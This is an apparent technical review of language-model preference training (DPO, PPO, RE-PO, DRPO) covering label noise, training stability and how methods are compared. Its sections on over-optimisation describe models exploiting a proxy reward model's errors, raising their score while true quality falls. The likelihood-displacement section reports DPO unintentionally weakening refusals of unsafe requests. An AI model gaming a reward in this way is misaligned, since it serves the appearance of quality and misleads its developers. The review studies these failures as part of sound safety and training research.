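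In one UltraFeedback example, the task was to give the topic of a text as a single number. Both answers began with the correct number and an explanation. The rejected answer ended there, while the chosen one continued with made-up questions and answers to them. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this preference label was correct, and most readers would probably agree that it looks wrong.

On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO improved DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO from both starting models, although simple label smoothing did better for SimPO from Llama 3 and CPO from Mistral. RE-PO's largest length-controlled gain over the standard loss, from 28.5% to 35.5% for DPO with Mistral, partly reflects tuning, because Cao and colleagues used the values of two settings that scored best on AlpacaEval 2 itself. The seven other combinations they report averaged 31.3%, a gain of 2.8 points rather than 7.0. All seven still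 beat plain DPO on the length-controlled measure, so RE-PO may well help, but by less than 7.0 points.

### Doubly robust training

Xu and colleagues proposed DRPO in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. The method deals with errors in the models that training relies on. DPO needs the right reference model and PPO needs an accurate reward model, but in theory DRPO needs only one of two models to be right.

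DRPO estimates how often the trained model's answers would beat the reference model's. The trained model writes new answers, and a preference model predicts how often each would beat the answers in the dataset. DRPO then corrects that prediction using the labelled pairs. If the preference model gave an answer a 60% chance of winning and it won, the error is 0.4. DRPO multiplies this error by the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and adds the result to the estimate. Only one of the preference and reference models needs to be accurate, because an accurate preference model's errors average zero, and with an accurate reference model the correction cancels the preference model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues limit the ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5 to reduce variance, so this guarantee holds only approximately.

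Neither part of DRPO protects against wrong labels, because the correction treats each label as correct. If labellers consistently prefer responses with broken links, DRPO will learn that preference.

For TL;DR, Xu and colleagues started from a public 1-billion-parameter SFT model, which they considered an imperfect match for the data. A small version of GPT-4o judged the summaries at temperature 1. The table gives DRPO's win rate against each of seven baselines, using a Bradley-Terry preference model.

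| Baseline | DRPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| IPO | 98.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| ORPO | 57.5% |

The baselines probably did not perform at their best. Xu and colleagues tuned PPO's KL penalty, but ran Dr. DPO at suggested settings and the other DPO variants at the defaults of a public code library. A method that loses 98.5% of the time has most likely failed to train properly. IPO matched DPO on Arena-Hard when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both from Llama 3.1 8B.

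DRPO also had an advantage unrelated to double robustness. It learned from three new answers per prompt, while offline variants such as rDPO and cDPO used only the fixed dataset. New answers have improved results in other comparisons, so they could account for much of DRPO's lead. PPO also learns from new answers, so it is a fairer comparison.

Xu and colleagues tuned PPO on HH over three KL penalties and three learning rates, using a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. DRPO with the same Bradley-Terry reward model beat PPO 57% of the time and was about level with DPO. A version of DRPO with a more flexible preference model did best. On AlpacaEval 2 prompts, which differ from the training data, that version did about as well as cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, and better than the other baselines.

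Xu and colleagues suggest that the three noise-aware variants did well on the AlpacaEval prompts because HH contains many wrong labels. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of wrong labels on either dataset. A fair test would flip a known share of the labels, sample the same number of new answers for every method, and retune each method at every noise level. Settings that suit clean labels may not suit noisy ones, so a baseline with fixed settings can seem more sensitive to wrong labels than its loss is.

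### When labellers want different things

Cao and colleagues came closest to testing natural disagreement. They trained on MultiPref, a dataset that records which of 227 people gave each label, so RE-PO could estimate each person's reliability. On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral 7B. With 805 prompts and the usual correlation between models, the margin of error on each gain is a little over 3 points, not counting variation between training runs. This makes the Llama gain reasonably convincing, but not the Mistral gain. RE-PO also did better with both starting models when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge.

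The experiment doesn't show that estimating each annotator's reliability separately caused the gains, because it didn't compare this with a version of RE-PO that used one reliability for all annotators. On the UltraFeedback data, RE-PO produced gains of similar size with a shared reliability.

Most labellers received high reliability estimates, and a minority received much lower ones. Cao and colleagues describe the minority as noisy, but the method can't distinguish a careless labeller from a careful one with unusual tastes. Suppose 70% of labellers want brief answers and 30% want detailed ones. On pairs that differ only in length, the labels split 70 to 30, as they would if everyone wanted brief answers and 30% of the labels had been flipped. Plain DPO's target would be 70% confidence that the brief answer is better, which at least preserves the split. With e = 0.3, cDPO smooths each label,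 and its target would be only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). rDPO treats the minority's labels as errors and is designed to remove their effect. RE-PO may go further, because a low reliability estimate also reduces a labeller's influence on other pairs, including those where labellers judge which answer is true.

Measuring robustness across groups of labellers requires a separate win rate for each group, judged by people from that group, with particular attention to the lowest. Cao and colleagues report only overall win rates from LLM judges. An overall rate can rise even if the down-weighted labellers like the answers less than before.

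## How stable is training, and how is instability measured?

Even when every label is right, results can vary between seeds, quality can peak and then decline, and a slight change in the learning rate can ruin a run. A method can have one of these problems without the others, so the common claim that DPO is more stable than PPO needs to be tested for each one.

### What to track during a run

| Quantity | Warning sign | What it can miss |
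|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score (PPO) | A sudden jump | Answers that exploit the reward model's errors |
| KL divergence from the reference model | A much faster rise than in similar runs | Whether the change improved the answers |
| Average answer length | A drift away from the lengths in the data | Repetitive text of normal length |
| Log-probability of chosen and rejected answers | A steep fall for the chosen ones | Which other answers gained the probability |
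| Win rate at each checkpoint | A peak followed by a decline | Faults that the judge overlooks or likes |

Some papers report KL divergence as a total per answer and others as an average per token, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A KL of 50 on a 50-token summary averages 1 per token. This means the tokens the trained model generates are typically about 2.7 times as probable as under the reference model, which is a large change.

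Only the win rate measures quality directly. It also takes the most work to track, because the model has to write new answers at every checkpoint and a judge has to compare them with other answers. Researchers may therefore be tempted to measure it only once, at the end of training.

### Over-optimisation against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can raise a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

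As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas described the gold score R well:

best-of-N: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each method's results. R is 0 at the start. The square root is convenient because KL behaves roughly like a squared distance.

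The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, a − b − b · log d, is zero, which gives log d = a/b − 1. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, log d is 1.5, so d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20.

| KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

At a KL of 148 the gain has disappeared, and beyond that the model is worse than before training. In the PPO experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. Reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example would move the peak from a KL of 20 to about 106 and raise the best score from 1.79 to 3.09, so a modestly better reward model can allow much more training.

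Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Random error alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, some answers would be picked because noise had raised their scores, but the gold score would still rise, only more slowly than the proxy's.

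A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off in these experiments. The gold score depended only on how much KL the run had used, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings. They also suggest, but did not test, collecting new human labels and retraining the reward model as the language model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds b · d · log k to the gold score. In the example, two rounds would add about 1.2 at the old peak.

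The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. But the gold model's labels contained no random errors, and the curves don't show any difference between those labels and what people want. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a more capable gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its newer formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

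### DPO follows a similar curve

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 TL;DR pairs, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, an older method whose loss reaches zero once β times the margin reaches 1. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven values of β. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries, at four points during a single pass through the data and again at the end.

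For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, and the peak often came early. With small values of β, which allowed the most movement from the reference model, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best in the first quarter of the training pass and then got worse while KL kept growing. In those runs, a developer who kept the last checkpoint would have ended up with a worse model than one who stopped at the peak.

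The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same β and started to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO usually stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and SLiC, as its fixed margin target would suggest, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

A win rate measured on 256 prompts has a margin of error of about 6 points, so one dip would be weak evidence. The pattern is more convincing because it recurred across 63 combinations of loss, model size and β. It also appeared in a smaller test of DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on HH.

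Rafailov and colleagues fitted the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-N formula, did about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The fit therefore shows that quality rises and then falls as distance grows, but not that DPO behaves more like reinforcement learning than like best-of-N.

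The usual training statistics didn't predict the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs a model ranked correctly was clearly related to its win rate. Adding the length term from Park and colleagues' 2024 paper didn't prevent the decline, so longer answers can't be the only cause.

A more basic cause is that DPO's loss doesn't directly constrain answers outside the dataset, a weakness that *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* also identified. Even when two labellers disagree about a pair, the loss can reach its minimum while the model puts nearly all its probability on a third answer that nobody has judged.

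### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for DPO's tendency to lower the probability of the chosen answer along with that of the rejected one. Whether it matters depends on which answers gain the lost probability. In this invented example, a labeller prefers "No" to "Never", and β is 0.1:

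| State of training | No | Never | Yes | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.693 |
| Intended result | 90% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 2.3 | 0.585 |
| Displacement | 20% | 1% | 79% | 2.3 | 0.585 |

In both of the other rows, "No" starts out twice as probable as "Never" and ends up 20 times as probable. The margin is log 10, or 2.3, so the loss is the same for a model that usually gives the preferred answer and one that usually gives its opposite.

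A simplified example shows how training could lead to the outcome in the last row. A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and has another list for every word. The better a word's list matches the hidden state, the more probable the word. Suppose each list is a single number, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2, and that a word's score is its number times the hidden state. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, −2 − (−3) = +1. Raising the hidden state by 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 2, but raises that of "Yes" by 2. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and training changes the words' lists too, but the principle is the same. When two answers are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining difference can point towards a different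 answer.

Razin and colleagues produced the effect with a single training prompt and one-word answers. In every run, the probability of the preferred word fell by at least 21 percentage points at some stage of training. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, averaged over ten runs, and forms of "Yes" were among the words whose probability rose most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the words that became more likely were variants such as "yes".

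The consequences were worse in a more realistic test, in which the researchers used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model was trained on pairs of its own answers. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B, and it fell similarly on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO often trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had trained OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never".

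Some decline in the probability of the chosen answers is normal, though. Rafailov and colleagues note that the SFT model has usually just learned to imitate these answers, so their average probability should fall as DPO moves the model away from that starting point. On TL;DR, the win rate first improved as that probability fell, and only later got worse. The log-probability of the chosen answers is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to stop training.

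One remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer probable. Another is to remove the pairs that cause the trouble. Write H_w and H_l for the sums of the model's hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers. Razin and colleagues score each pair by

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

where the first term is large when the two answers look similar to the model. On UltraFeedback, groups of pairs with higher scores consistently produced a larger fall in the chosen answers' probability. The researchers then adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of their safety pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, and raised it by more than DPO on all the pairs with an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back. The discarded pairs mostly contained two refusals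 or two harmful answers, so a developer might get much of the benefit by simply requiring one of each.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, put a safeguard into the training objective instead. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step changes the chosen answer's probability in proportion to

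‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

This is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is sufficiently longer. It can't be negative if the chosen answer's gradient is at least as long as the rejected one's. Their method therefore adds a penalty when the rejected answer's gradient is longer, and combines SFT and DPO in one nested optimisation. They report more accurate reasoning than with standard DPO. A drawback is that the rejected answer may also become more probable when the chosen answer's gradient is longer.

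Raising the chosen answer's probability doesn't guarantee a good result either. Jian and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with standard DPO on pairs of answers to 11 × 12. The correct answers in the pairs became more probable, but so did the answer the model had originally favoured, which was in none of the pairs. DPO can therefore make a model more likely to repeat an existing mistake if its original answer was wrong.

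### What β controls in DPO

In theory, β sets how closely DPO keeps the model to its reference. Kruzhilov shows that it also sets the size of the updates. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

−β · σ(−β · margin)

At the start the margin is 0 and the slope is −β/2. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the first update is therefore ten times as large at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.001. A very small β can leave the model almost unchanged, even though it should allow the model to move furthest.

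This happened when Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3. The final KL was highest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 per token, and was 0.54 at β = 0.01. With the smallest β, 0.0005, the model barely moved. A simple calculation reproduces the pattern. If training effectively stops once the slope is smaller than some tolerance τ, the final margin is

(1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

as long as β is more than twice τ. Below that, training never gets going. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6 times τ. With the fitted τ of about 0.0006, the peak comes at β = 0.0028, and at the common setting of β = 0.1 the predicted margin is only about a tenth of the maximum. At ordinary values, then, raising β should still keep the model closer to its reference, and the reversal occurs only at very small ones. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which most language-model training uses, also hide much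 of the effect by rescaling the updates.

The loss depends only on β times the margin, so it doesn't show how far a model has moved. A margin of 200 with β = 0.01 and a margin of 100 with β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.127, although the first model has moved much further. In two runs on UltraFeedback with these values of β, the learning rate was twice as high for β = 0.01. The runs had nearly identical losses on held-out pairs, but their KL differed by a factor of about three and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

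Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and shifting it so that it starts at zero:

(1/β) · log[ (1 + exp(−β · margin)) / 2 ]

The best possible model is unchanged, but the initial slope is now −1/2 for every β, and the two runs have visibly different loss curves. The change makes β easier to tune and a run easier to monitor, but it isn't meant to improve the final model. With suitably adjusted learning rates, the old and new losses showed no significant difference in downstream scores over eight seeds.

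### What it takes to reproduce PPO

Some of PPO's reputation for instability comes from code that leaves out small but necessary steps. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 TL;DR experiment and listed 25 relevant implementation details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained Pythia models of the same three sizes as Rafailov and colleagues, with four random seeds per size and the same learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO.

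Several details concern how a summary ends. Training code often uses the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts. Because the code ignores padding, it also ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model also gives a meaningful score only at the end marker, because it was trained only on scores at that position. Huang and colleagues therefore gave any summary without an end marker a fixed score of −1, which prevents meaningless rewards and discourages overlong summaries.

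The researchers also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same answer gets a different probability each time, so PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities differs from 1 before the model has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. They also started the value model from the reward model, which can improve the first updates. Rescaling the rewards within each batch was optional. It produced shorter summaries with a lower win rate, but made little difference to the win rate among summaries of similar length.

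With these details in place, GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries above the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. PPO also beat SFT at every summary length, so the judge's bias toward longer text doesn't fully explain PPO's lead.

Two of the runs at 1 billion parameters failed, with KL values of about 50 and 85 and win rates below 20%. Some of their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. Huang and colleagues note that these two runs had earned higher rewards, even after subtracting the KL penalty. The failure was therefore visible only in the KL and the text, not in the reward curves.

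The reward model was probably a large part of the problem. At 1 billion parameters, it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% at the two larger sizes. PPO had successfully maximised a poor target. Researchers comparing only the smallest models could easily have attributed the reward model's fault to PPO.

### How one β or one checkpoint can reverse a ranking

Suppose methods A and B both follow the curve in the worked example, but A moves the model further at any given β. At a small β, A reaches a KL of 64 and B reaches 4, so B leads by 1.45 to 1.35. At a larger β, A reaches 16 and B reaches 1, so A leads by 1.78 to 1.00. The two methods produce the same quality at the same KL, so each ranking reflects only how far the two runs moved the model.

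Which method scores higher can also depend on the checkpoint. In Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test with flipped labels, DPO beat PPO's final score after 200 steps and at the end of training, but not after 400 steps.

The remedy is to train each method at several values of β, test several checkpoints from each run, and plot quality against KL. If the points for two methods lie on the same curve, the methods differ only in how far they moved the model. If one method's points lie above the other's across the whole KL range, its advantage doesn't depend on a lucky choice of β or stopping point. The 2023 DPO paper did this for film reviews, which is stronger evidence than its single win rates on TL;DR.

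This kind of plot is less useful for comparing methods that work very differently. Best-of-N has a KL of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 3.9 for N = 128. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. They advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised, because a model can change in ways that raise its KL without affecting the reward. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. Comparing the best quality each method achieves is also useful because it doesn't depend on how a method uses KL.

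Picking the best checkpoint is a form of tuning, so every method needs the same number of checkpoints and a separate set of prompts for the final test. For DPO, the model has to write answers for a judge to compare, because the loss on held-out pairs doesn't show which checkpoint is best.

### Is DPO more stable than PPO?

DPO is easier to implement than PPO. Of the 25 implementation details listed by Huang and colleagues, 16 concern the reward model or PPO, and a DPO run doesn't need most of them. It still depends on correct end markers, padding and data order. The seed fault in Li's study shows that simple offline code can fail without anyone noticing.

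PPO was less repeatable at small sizes. Two of the four runs failed at 1 billion parameters, while the larger models had no such failures. Online DPO can also collapse, as Oh and colleagues found with Gemma-2B. Huang and colleagues also trained DPO with four seeds, but they used those models to compare how accurately the two approaches rank pairs, so it is unclear how much the win rates would vary from seed to seed.

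Neither PPO nor DPO is clearly less sensitive to its settings. Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate for PPO that worked at both larger model sizes, though they took most of the other settings from OpenAI's experiment. DPO has fewer settings, but a fair number of those Ahrabian and colleagues tried produced models worse than the SFT model. Changing β can also change the size of DPO's updates, so tuning β alone may unintentionally change the speed of training.

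DPO has no clear advantage over PPO in resisting over-optimisation during long training. On TL;DR, DPO's quality could peak within a quarter of one pass through the data. Huang and colleagues trained PPO for the equivalent of 8.6 passes through the prompts and still got good results from the larger models. However, the experiments differ too much to rank the methods, and PPO's quality may also have peaked before training ended.

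Likelihood displacement counts against DPO more directly. PPO scores the answers the model currently writes, so if probability moves from refusals to harmful answers, a competent reward model will give those answers low scores. Standard DPO never scores the answers that gain probability. It also generates no text during training, whereas PPO produces samples that someone can read at every step. In Huang and colleagues' failed runs, reading a few summaries would have revealed the missing spaces long before the end.
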